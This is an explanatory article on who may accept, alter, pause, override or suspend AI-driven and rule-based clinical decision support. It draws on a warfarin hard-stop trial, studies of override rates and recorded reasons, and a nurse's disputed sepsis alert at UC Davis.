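# Who may stop or change an AI-driven clinical intervention, and how the decision is recorded

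## The stages of an AI-driven intervention and the staff involved

Clinical decision support is software that gives hospital and clinic staff alerts, risk scores, recommendations or draft orders about a particular patient. Some of it follows fixed rules, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Other products use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning statistical models trained on the records of earlier patients. An AI-driven intervention is a test, treatment or change in care that an AI system recommends, starts or adjusts. These systems range from software that shows a nurse a score, which has no effect unless the nurse acts, to devices that change a dose automatically.

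Any AI system that drives treatment will sometimes be wrong, either in general or for a particular patient. Who may stop it or change what it proposed depends on how far the treatment has progressed, the licence of the person who notices the problem, the employer's rules and the controls the manufacturer provided.

### One patient through seven stages

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes into hospital with a blood clot in his lung. He needs heparin, a drug that keeps clots from growing but causes bleeding if the dose is too high, and the hospital has software that recommends a rate for the drip. A healthcare assistant weighs him and types in the weight (data entry). The software calculates a rate and displays it (output). A physician compares the rate with what she knows about him, including a stomach ulcer that the software has no field for (review). She signs an order, which a pharmacist checks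 (order), and a nurse sets the pump and starts it (execution). Hours later, a blood test shows how fast his blood clots, and the software proposes a new rate (monitoring). A committee not involved in his care looks at how the software performs across all patients (oversight).

At each stage, staff can accept the output, letting it go forward unchanged, or alter it, accepting it with a change such as a lower rate. Pausing means holding one patient's treatment until someone with authority decides. Overriding means going against the output for one patient. Suspending means taking the system out of use for a ward, a hospital or all patients.

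| Stage | Accept | Alter | Pause | Override | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Confirm the weight | Correct it | Hold the calculation until someone reweighs him | Work out the rate by hand | Cut off a faulty data feed |
| Output | Let the rate go to the physician | Rerun it with better data | Keep it off the order screen during a check | Discard it | Hide the recommendation on every screen |
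| Review | Agree with the rate | Choose a lower one | Wait for a colleague's opinion | Choose another drug, or none | Tell all prescribers to dose without the software |
| Order | Sign the draft | Edit, then sign | Leave it unsigned during a query | Delete it and write a different order | Switch off draft orders |
| Execution | Start the pump as ordered | Change the rate on a new order or under a protocol | Hold the drip and call the prescriber | Decline to give the drug and tell the prescriber | Take all pumps off automatic control |
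| Monitoring | Follow the new rate | Take a smaller step | Repeat the blood test first | Keep the old rate | Return the ward to manual adjustment |
| Oversight | Leave the system in use | Change a threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable | Withdraw the system |

A stage is a stop-point only if the process waits there for a person or a person can halt it there. In this man's case, nothing reaches the pump until the physician signs. If the software could set the pump, review, order and execution would happen without a pause, and the first real chance to intervene would come at monitoring, with the drug already in his blood. Pausing is not always the safe choice, because the clot can grow while the drip is off. Someone therefore has to be available to decide soon after a pause what to do next.

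Suspending an AI system affects patients whom the person deciding has never seen, so hospitals usually leave the decision to people well above bedside staff. Teaching slides from Florida State University summarise two American frameworks for this. According to the slides, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework covers monitoring after launch, override mechanisms and decommissioning. The slides also describe 2025 guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, that calls for formal oversight with board-level accountability.

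Authority can also move from one profession to another during care. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A nursing perspective on human-AI collaboration in personalized breast cancer care pathways*, propose a table that assigns authority at each stage. In screening, the clinician holds final responsibility and must override the risk score when it conflicts with her own assessment. In treatment planning, the oncologist shares the decision, and the nurse brings in what the patient values. After treatment, the nurse interprets the symptom alerts and a physician reviews those she escalates. The paper also proposes sending a case to a multidisciplinary team or a governance lead when the software reports low confidence, runs outside its validated scope, or disagrees with the clinician where the risk is high. It is a perspective article, not a trial, so how the scheme would work on a busy ward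 is an open question.

### What each profession may ordinarily do

Physicians have the widest powers over one patient's treatment, because they may write, change and cancel orders. The Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 482.23* now also lets US hospitals give drugs on the orders of other practitioners, if state law, hospital policy and the medical staff's bylaws permit it. The Federal Register (2012) records this change. State law here includes scope of practice, the acts that a professional's licence or registration allows. Under this scheme, the heparin rate on the screen is not an order until one of these people signs for it or a standing protocol covers it.

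A registered nurse ordinarily cannot write the order, but she may question it and may refuse to carry it out. Texas has unusually explicit rules on this. ATrain Education's *TX*, a course on nursing law, quotes the state's standard that a nurse must clarify any order she has reason to believe is inaccurate, ineffective or contraindicated, and must notify the prescriber if she decides not to give the treatment. The Texas Board of Nursing, which licenses nurses there, holds that the duty to keep patients safe supersedes both a physician's order and a facility's policy, a standard that a Texas appeals court upheld in 1983. A nurse at the pump may therefore hold the heparin and call the prescriber, but she may not choose a new rate herself, because Texas law excludes diagnosis and prescribing from nursing.

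A standing protocol narrows that gap. Physicians sign it in advance for a type of patient, and it sets the conditions under which a nurse may start or adjust treatment. Under a heparin protocol, for example, the nurse can raise or lower the drip rate in fixed steps according to the blood test, without calling the physician. The Texas Board of Nursing allows nurses to choose among the tasks in such orders if none requires independent medical judgment. For patients no physician has examined yet, Texas also expects the orders to state the training each act requires and when the nurse must contact the physician immediately, and it expects a review at least once a year. Federal conditions also apply. According to the American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026), hospitals may use standing orders if medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders approve and regularly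 review them, if they follow evidence-based guidelines and have clear criteria for starting, and if a responsible practitioner promptly signs off on each use.

In the US, a hospital document is a standing order if it lets a nurse start a treatment before any physician has ordered it, whatever the document is called. A list of options from which a physician builds an order is a menu and does not need the approval required for a standing order. The physician can later cancel a treatment started under a standing order, or decline to sign for it if it was not medically necessary, and the patient's record must show that. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation to a physician seems comparable to a menu item, while one that prompts a nurse to begin treatment would need the full approval required for a standing order.

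Staff in England have less room for judgement. The BMA, the British doctors' association, says that staff who are not qualified prescribers need one of three instructions before they give a prescription-only medicine: a signed prescription, a patient specific direction, or a patient group direction (PGD), which covers a defined group of patients. A doctor, a pharmacist and a member of the profession that will use the PGD should draw it up, according to the government's guidance, *Patient group directions*. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Introduction to PGDs* states that professionals may not use clinical judgement beyond the PGD's criteria or delegate the supply or administration of the medicine. A nurse working under a PGD could not follow software that recommended a dose outside it, even if the advice were good. In *GP mythbuster 19*, CQC, the English care regulator, lists registered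 nurses, paramedics and pharmacists among those who may use a PGD, and healthcare assistants, nursing associates and physician associates among those who may not.

Pharmacists usually check an order before the drug leaves the pharmacy and call the prescriber when a dose looks wrong. Whether they may also refuse to release the drug or change the dose themselves depends on local law and hospital policy.

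Healthcare assistants and other unregistered staff measure, record and report. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Delegation Don'ts* summarises the state's rules for care in independent living settings. Under these rules, the tasks that registered nurses may not delegate to unregistered staff include making assessments that need nursing judgment, taking telephone orders for medicines and, with exceptions, calculating doses. An assistant therefore has no authority over the heparin rate. But an assistant who enters 180 pounds as 180 kilograms could more than double a dose based on weight.

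Even within one state, employers determine much of what staff may do. Texas lets each facility decide whether a licensed vocational nurse, who trains for about a year, may adjust an intravenous drip.

### Permission, control and protection

A nurse who thinks the software is wrong needs permission, control and protection, which discussions of "the right to override" tend to blur together. Permission is a rule, in law or hospital policy, that allows her to depart from the software's output. Control is a working button, field or switch for doing so. Protection is a rule against punishing her for using it.

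A person can easily have the ability to stop or change an intervention without the permission to do so, or the reverse. Anyone at the bedside can press stop on a pump, including visitors, who have no permission to. A nurse may be permitted to disregard a risk score but have no option on the screen to decline it. On medication screens, the design often determines what the user can do. A soft stop lets the user pass the alert, sometimes after giving a reason, while a hard stop blocks the order unless the user changes it or someone else authorises it.

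Protection is the hardest of these to obtain. Texas has a safe harbor procedure for a nurse who believes that an assignment would make her breach her duty to a patient. She must tell her supervisor when the request is made and give the required information, normally in writing. A committee of nurses can then judge the situation, and the Texas Board of Nursing cannot act against her licence over it. The procedure depends on whether the law requires her employer to have a peer review plan, and because it concerns assignments, it is unclear whether it covers a dispute over a single software output. The law also protects a nurse who invokes safe harbor in good faith from retaliation by her employer, but the Board has no authority over employment. Its *Workplace and Employment* page can only refer a nurse who faces retaliation to a private lawyer.

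Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues (2025) write in *Regulating at the AI frontier* that nurses may bear responsibility for outcomes influenced by an AI output even where they had no authority to override it. They reviewed American legislation up to March 31, 2025 and found that 12 states had enacted AI laws relevant to healthcare, none of which protected nurses' scope of practice or autonomy. Bills that would do so were pending in Illinois, Minnesota, Oregon, California and Maine. Californian and federal bills have since addressed the right to override specifically.

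The American Nurses Association (2026) published the findings of an expert meeting it held in April 2026. According to a summary by HIT Consultant (2026), a founding principle is that nurses remain the final accountable decision-makers. A nurse can be accountable in this sense and still have no means of stopping or changing an AI-driven intervention.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Staff who have permission, control and protection can still use them badly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output because a machine gave it, and to disregard evidence against it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the source of the best experimental estimate of this bias. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust,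 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters simulated the system and chose its error rate, so the figures do not carry over to a working hospital, but the finding that wrong suggestions reduce accuracy is hard to dismiss.

The remedy for automation bias is to override more of the AI's wrong outputs, which is different from overriding it more often. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students were the group most likely to follow wrong advice about ear infections and also the most likely to stick with their own mistakes when the advice was right. Simply urging them to disagree more would have corrected the first problem but worsened the second. Few tested tools exist to help staff at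 the bedside. In *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built a seven-part guide to questioning AI recommendations, but their 31 reviewers rated its relevance at 0.78, below the team's preset threshold of 0.90.

An override button also does not help when the software misses something, such as a patient's bleeding, because there is no output to override. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared, from errors of commission, where she follows wrong advice.

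Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts because there are too many. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for alerts about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the true alerts as well. More overrides would make this worse. Fewer but better alerts help. One academic medical centre in the same drug-safety review had an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later inspection. It withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the volume by 75% and improved acceptance. Sending an alert to the right person at the right time can also make it better. A doctor in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue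 and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single message, which the system did not provide, saying that all the blood tests were back.

A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, though. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports 1,243 firings of an alert about blood pressure in kidney disease. Users overrode 59.6% of them, and the most common reason they chose, in 22.7% of all firings, was that they would repeat the measurement, which is often appropriate. Measures against automation bias and alert fatigue can also conflict. A box that asks nurses to confirm each recommendation they accept might limit automation bias for a week or two, but after that it becomes another prompt to click through and adds to alert fatigue.

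## Medication alerts that block an order or ask for a reason

Most research on overrides concerns drug alerts, which warn a prescriber entering an order about an allergy, an interaction or a dose. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and don't use AI. But an order drafted by an AI system would pass through the same steps and the same people, so these studies are a good guide to what happens when software can block a treatment or require a reason for it.

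### From signature to dose

Suppose the man with the clot in his lung has switched from heparin to warfarin, a tablet that also prevents clotting, and then develops a urinary infection. A resident physician chooses trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin.

Until she signs the order in the hospital's computerised physician order entry (CPOE) system, only she can stop it, because nobody else has seen it. Once she signs, the software checks the new drug against the patient's other medicines, allergies and test results. No member of staff intervenes at this step, but whoever maintains the rules has already decided which combinations will trigger an alert. If the software finds none of these combinations, the order goes straight to the pharmacy.

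If the pair is on the list, the resident sees a soft stop, which she can override, or a hard stop, which blocks the order. Some hard stops let the order through once she has consulted a pharmacist or a specialist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. If she has to give a reason for going ahead, she picks one from a list or writes her own. Her reason can help stop the drug only if someone reads it before the patient takes the first dose.

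An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai has unusually explicit rules for what happens when a pharmacist refuses a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the hospital's three levels of alert. A reminder only informs the physician. A warning requires the physician to change the prescription or write a reason for keeping it. A mandatory alert blocks the prescription until the physician changes it. When a physician answers a warning with a reason, the prescription goes to a pharmacist if one is online. The pharmacist can approve or refuse it, but if the pharmacist does not answer within 30 seconds, the software issues it anyway. The physician can also reject a refusal by writing another reason. In 2024 pharmacists refused 220 prescriptions. Physicians rejected 60 of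 these refusals, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions were issued.

The nurse is the last person who can stop the drug. She can hold it and call the prescriber, but she may wrongly assume that a pharmacist has already checked it. Many wards keep medicines in automated dispensing cabinets, which have an override function that lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. The function is meant for emergencies, but *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent use and lists queues at the cabinet as one possible cause. A hospital will misread its figures if it counts cabinet overrides together with alert overrides, because a cabinet override skips a pharmacist's check rather than rejecting the software's advice.

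### The warfarin trial

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a block on this pair of drugs and published the results in 2010. Pharmacists at the university's main hospital already phoned any clinician who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians continued to do so. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals (1,872 resident physicians and 99 nurse practitioners) to a new on-screen alert or the usual phone call. The trial began in August 2006 and was meant to last seven months.

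Clinicians saw an alert that prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin had to discontinue the antibiotic first. A clinician whose patient urgently needed the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy. Clinicians could also get past the alert on screen by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems. The alert did not mention this option, and clinicians used it for only seven alerts. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, called the design a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could pass it only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

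The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block. In the phone-call group, they did so for 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert. After adjustment for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

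The ten-minute measure is rough, though. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 undesired responses in the group with the block were reorders of warfarin. The alert's instructions allowed clinicians to order warfarin once they stopped the antibiotic, so some of the 78 reorders may have followed those instructions. The measure may also understate the effect of the phone call, since it would not count a case where a pharmacist changed a physician's mind after 20 minutes.

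The trial also did not compare a hard stop with a soft one. Clinicians in the control group got a phone call from a pharmacist, not the easily overridden pop-up described in HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*. The same research group tested something closer to a soft stop in another trial, reported in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). That trial compared two alerts for warfarin prescribed with anti-inflammatory painkillers, one that clinicians had to answer and a commercial one that they could ignore. Requiring an answer brought no improvement.

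The investigators also checked every month for patients whose treatment had suffered, and found four in the group with the block. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The university's ethics board judged this serious enough to stop the trial in February 2007. Before the trial began, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

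Accounts differ on whether the block hurt anyone. A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine said in a press release that none of the four was harmed. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people". Both accounts can be true if going three days without a needed drug counts as a harm in itself, since the patient ran the risk whether or not a clot formed. It is also unclear whether the block did more good than harm overall. Strom and Schinnar point out that to find out, someone would have to review the records of the patients who received both drugs for harm caused by the interaction.

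Treatment lapsed for days even though a phone call could release the order, probably because the alert stopped the order and left the next step entirely to a busy resident. Nobody else was responsible for noticing that a patient was now without his warfarin. Under the older arrangement, the order stayed in effect while the pharmacist and the physician talked. Both hospitals were using pharmacist calls when the results came out, and according to Strom, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

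### How often staff override, and how often they are right

Articles on drug alerts still cite an override range of 49% to 96%, which describes software from about twenty years ago. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) credits the range to van der Sijs and colleagues, who published it in 2006, but *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* credits it to a different team.

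Newer figures vary even more. Prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026. They overrode 81.3% of all interrupting alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a much rarer alert, which warns that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 37% of these alerts between 2020 and 2024, with rates of 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. In Shanghai, 67% of the prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024 were still issued.

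These percentages are based on more than one definition of an override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study in an emergency department, inferred overrides from order logs, counting a dose alert as overridden if the physician left the dose unchanged and an interaction alert as overridden if the physician ordered both drugs. Tang and colleagues counted whether the prescription was issued, so a physician who corrected the dose and then issued the prescription could be counted the same way as one who ignored the warning.

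An override rate also doesn't show whether the prescriber was right, so reviewers have to check the patient's chart. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 studies from a search that ended in 2019. Typically, a group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and experience. Reviewers, most often pharmacists, then compared the override and its stated reason with the chart. For example, overriding a dose alert with the reason "will monitor as recommended" could count as appropriate if earlier evidence showed that monitoring helped such patients.

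The table gives the lowest and highest results for each type of alert. They come from the review's study-by-study figures, which do not always match the ranges in its summary.

| Type of alert | Studies with a result | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 7 | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 2 | 82% to 98% |
| Drug not on the hospital's approved list | 2 | 57% to 83% |
| Dose | 3 | 44% to 89% |
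| Kidney function | 4 | 12% to 88% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 8 | 0% to 84% |
| Risk in older patients | 2 | 14% to 57% |

Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so a value of 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers agree on 95 of 100 cases and chance would produce agreement on 60, kappa is 0.35 divided by 0.40, or about 0.88.

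Reviewers within a study often agree closely, but results range from 0% to 84% between studies. This is probably because reviewers who share a set of criteria will agree with each other whether or not the criteria are sound. Two studies with the same first author and overlapping dates found 12% of interaction overrides appropriate among outpatients and 62% in a teaching hospital. Different patients and stricter criteria may each explain part of that gap. A hospital that disciplined a physician over an "inappropriate" override would need to show that other reasonable criteria would have led to the same verdict.

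Results also depend on which cases a study includes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* took its 496 overrides of interaction alerts from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so its results describe prescribers who override alerts unusually often. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that allergy alerts were the kind prescribers most often overrode inappropriately, the opposite of the pattern in the table. A hospital cannot safely rely on another hospital's figures to decide which alerts to switch off.

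*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found only 85 of 289 overrides of kidney alerts appropriate (29%). In most of the 85, a single test result had triggered the alert, and the physician could see that the patient's kidney function had only temporarily fallen below the drug's threshold.

The Alabama study cites earlier research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs. But accepting an alert can also be wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 medicines whose alerts physicians often overrode, and judged 28 of the alerts clinically relevant. Physicians did not override 182 of the alerts. Even if these included all 28 relevant ones, the other 154 were irrelevant, and a hospital that reviews only overrides would miss them.

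### What the recorded reasons are worth

A later reviewer usually starts with the reason the prescriber gave. In the Alabama hospital, the two most common reasons were "Interaction noted, will take precautions", for 43% of overrides, and "Chart Review: No action", for 29%. The first does not specify the precautions, and the second barely explains the override. Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless option, such as the default.

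The charts suggest a much better explanation for many of these overrides. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the same drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Only about 10% of alerts involved the exact drug listed as the allergen. The rest involved related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. Yet none of the nine most common recorded reasons was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and prescribers marked the allergy information as incorrect in only 0.4% of overrides. Judging by the recorded reasons alone, prescribers were taking precautions in tens of thousands of cases, but the charts suggest that the allergy lists needed cleaning up.

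Fixed lists make reasons easy to count but limit what prescribers can say. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the study of blood pressure alerts in kidney disease, the list offered four plans, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart, and "other". Users also typed 98 comments. Some wrote that another physician was responsible for the decision, that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, or that they disagreed with the advice. None of these reasons was on the list, and each would call for a different response from the hospital. For example, the alert is going to the wrong person if another physician is responsible, while the rule may need changing if prescribers disagree with the advice.

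Free-text reasons take time to write, and someone has to read them. In Shanghai, physicians wrote reasons for 25,844 flagged prescriptions in 2024, and 97% of those prescriptions went out. Pharmacists reviewed 1,384 prescriptions that year, and the 30 seconds ran out in 295 of those reviews. Most of the reasons therefore went unread before the patient could collect the medicine. In the two Saudi hospitals, prescribers gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides.

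A reviewer can verify some reasons more easily than others. If the prescriber chose "will monitor", the reviewer can check the chart to see whether anyone ordered the blood test. If she chose "patient tolerated before", the reviewer can check the record of earlier doses. "Benefit outweighs risk" is a judgement, and the reviewer can only guess at the benefit unless the prescriber adds a few words about it. A useful list of reasons would therefore be short and specific to the type of alert, have no option selected in advance, and ask for a few words of free text when the reason is a judgement.

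### Software that filters alerts or learns from overrides

If prescribers dismiss nearly every alert, one solution is to show fewer of them. The Alabama study estimates that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts with a simple rule that checks whether the patient has had the drug before. But a record of an earlier dose shows only that the patient received the drug, not that he tolerated it. The study also raises the possibility that the hospital's prescribers override alerts out of habit. If so, the rule would count doses given after careless overrides as evidence of safety.

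Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021), in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, worked towards a filter based on data from past patients taking vitamin K antagonists, the class of drugs that includes warfarin. Other researchers have built models that predict which alerts a prescriber will override, so that the hospital can hide those alerts or audit the overrides. But tired prescribers may override alerts they should have heeded, and a model trained on those overrides could hide such alerts. The hospital also needs a log of the alerts the software hides, because a hidden alert leaves no override to review.

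Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose training an AI system on clinicians' overrides to improve its advice. They developed the idea at a company called Altitude and have not yet published a validation. They sort overrides by cause. A clinician may have information the software lacks, for example that the patient has stopped taking his tablets. She may have the same information and disagree. She may agree but have no time, or a clinic protocol may prevent her from following the advice. Or she may lack the skill or confidence to carry it out. They propose that only disagreement based on the same information should directly change the software's recommendations.

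Their main example is a type of drug for heart failure called an SGLT2 inhibitor. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start it because they have never prescribed one. A system that learned from overrides alone would conclude that the advice was bad and stop giving it, although the advice was right and the clinicians needed training. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. To prevent it, they give more weight to clinicians whom the system rates as skilled in the relevant area:

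P(clinician prefers her own choice) = σ(β × [value of her choice − value of the recommendation])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β rises with the clinician's estimated skill. The values depend on the patient and on how the clinic is paid. If the clinician's choice is better by one unit, the model's probability that she will choose it is about 95% when β is 3 and 62% when β is 0.5. At the lower β, her override is only weak evidence of which option was better.

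The proposal distinguishes between overrides with different causes, which an override rate alone does not. But clinicians do not state which kind of override they are making, so the system has to infer it from patterns and also estimate their skill. If it gave a newly qualified nurse practitioner a low rating, it would discount her objections even when she was right. A clinician who knew that each override affected her skill rating might also override less often, which would defeat the purpose.

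### Hard stops and the second professional

The argument for hard stops is that soft stops achieve little when there are too many of them. At the Shanghai hospital, 1% of prescriptions flagged with a reminder did not go out, compared with 54% of those flagged with a warning and 97% of those flagged with a mandatory alert. If the hospital kept mandatory alerts for the clearest errors, that explains some of the difference. But it seems unlikely that physicians would have corrected nearly all of the prescriptions with mandatory alerts after only a reminder. Poly and colleagues also regard hard stops as a possible way to reduce inappropriate overrides, provided hospitals use them judiciously.

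Of the 69 studies of drug alerts that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 found better prescribing, but only 11 reported what happened to patients. Better prescribing was a more common finding in non-randomised studies (50 of 56) than in randomised trials (8 of 13). One of the randomised trials, on interaction alerts, found shorter stays in intensive care. Most of the studies did not meet the review's quality criteria, and the review does not establish that blocking an order is safer than warning about it.

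The effect of a hard stop also depends on its rule, and changing a single rule can greatly increase the number of prescriptions flagged. In April 2024, pharmacists in Shanghai revised the dose limits for mometasone, a nasal spray, in children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four mometasone prescriptions a month for an inappropriate dose. In May it flagged 3,022. Mometasone accounted for 37% of all prescriptions the system intercepted that year. We can't tell from the counts alone whether physicians had been giving thousands of children the wrong dose or the new rule was too strict. If the rule was too strict, a hard stop would have blocked thousands of acceptable prescriptions until someone corrected it.

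The warfarin trial is the strongest evidence against hard stops because the case for a block was so good there. Strom called the interaction one of the "very, very few" that research has shown to matter. The hospitals blocked only that drug pair, gave clinicians two ways to get past the alert and checked the results every month, yet four patients still missed treatment they needed. Blocking a less important interaction without monthly checks could cause similar delays that might go unnoticed, and for less benefit.

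A hard stop makes most sense when the order is almost certainly wrong and waiting would do the patient little harm. It would suit a heparin rate based on a weight of 180 kilograms for a patient who weighed 180 pounds in the clinic last month, since someone can reweigh him in minutes. It is a poor choice for warfarin with the antibiotic, because a minority of patients need both drugs and can suffer if either is missing.

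For orders like that, a common compromise is to let a second professional, usually a pharmacist, release the order. The prescriber cannot click past the alert alone, but a patient with an unusual need can still get the drug. Penn and Shanghai both used versions of this, but they differed in what happened if nobody acted. At Penn the order stayed blocked until the clinician called the pharmacy, which risked delay. In Shanghai the prescription went out after 30 seconds, barely enough time to open a chart, so a bad order could easily go through when the pharmacist was busy.

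A safer version would assign the follow-up to someone. For the man with the urinary infection, the software could block the new antibiotic, leave his warfarin in place, and notify the pharmacist and the resident at the same time. The pharmacist would have a set time to release the antibiotic or suggest another one, perhaps an hour for a stable patient and a few minutes for a critically ill one. If the time ran out, the order would pass to a named senior physician instead of going through by default or sitting unseen. No trial has compared this arrangement with an ordinary hard stop or with a pharmacist's phone call, and it would work at night only if a pharmacist were on duty.

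## Sepsis alerts and the nurse's power to decline them

A sepsis alert usually appears before anyone has ordered anything, whereas a drug alert interrupts a prescriber who has already decided on a treatment. Often a nurse sees the sepsis alert first. The nurse must either start a protocol that they may think is wrong for the patient, or decline and be held responsible if the patient turns out to have an infection.

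Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It affects more than 1.7 million American adults a year and is the leading cause of death in hospitals, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). Treatment works best early, so hospitals began using software to find these patients long before the current wave of AI products. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026) reports that the University of Kansas Health System has used AI since 2013, starting with a model built to catch emergencies early.

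### From vital signs to a blood test

The software reads the patient's electronic record. Nurses enter his temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure every few hours, and the laboratory adds results such as the white cell count and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Older warning scores give each reading a number of points that experts chose in advance. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, contrast these fixed scores with models that learn from data which patterns tend to come before trouble. A sepsis model of this second kind takes its weights from the records of earlier patients, some of whom developed sepsis. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

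risk = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here σ is the same function as in the override model that Singh and colleagues propose. Each x is 1 if a reading is abnormal and 0 if it is normal, each w is the weight for that reading, and b is the starting value.

For the man with the urinary infection, suppose b is −5, fever and a fast pulse each have a weight of 1, and an abnormal white cell count has a weight of 1.5. (These weights are invented, and real models use many more inputs and track how they change over time.) With all three signs, his total is −1.5, which is a risk of 18%. With only the fever and fast pulse, it is −3, a risk of 5%. If the hospital has set the alert to fire at 15%, his nurse gets an alert only if his white cell count is also abnormal.

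The threshold also determines how many alerts are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the software catches 16 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 980. Nurses would get 114 alerts, and 98 of them (86%) would be false. Raising the threshold would prevent some of the false alerts but miss more patients with sepsis. A nurse who doubted an alert would usually be right, but occasionally the patient would have sepsis and dismissing the alert would be dangerous.

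A standing protocol sets out the treatment that follows an alert. The nurse typically checks the patient for signs of infection, then draws blood to measure lactate and culture any bacteria. Some protocols also have the nurse start intravenous fluids. Antibiotics usually need a prescriber's order, though a protocol can include the first dose.

A wrong alert does more harm at each successive step. An unnecessary blood test costs money and requires a needle stick. The usual first dose of fluid is 30 millilitres per kilogram, or 2.4 litres for an 80-kilogram man, which can cause fluid to build up in the lungs of a patient with failing kidneys or a weak heart. Unnecessary antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and contribute to antibiotic resistance. It therefore matters which of these steps a nurse may decline on her own.

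### The nurse at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023 about an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of the story in Becker's Hospital Review, says she was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. Her doubt was medically reasonable, because leukaemia and its treatment can push the white cell count far outside the normal range without any infection. In the invented example above, an abnormal white cell count was enough to set off an alert, but it is unclear which readings did so for Beebe's patient.

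Beebe said the hospital's rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the software flagged a patient, and that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert. She believed she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the blood, although this could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

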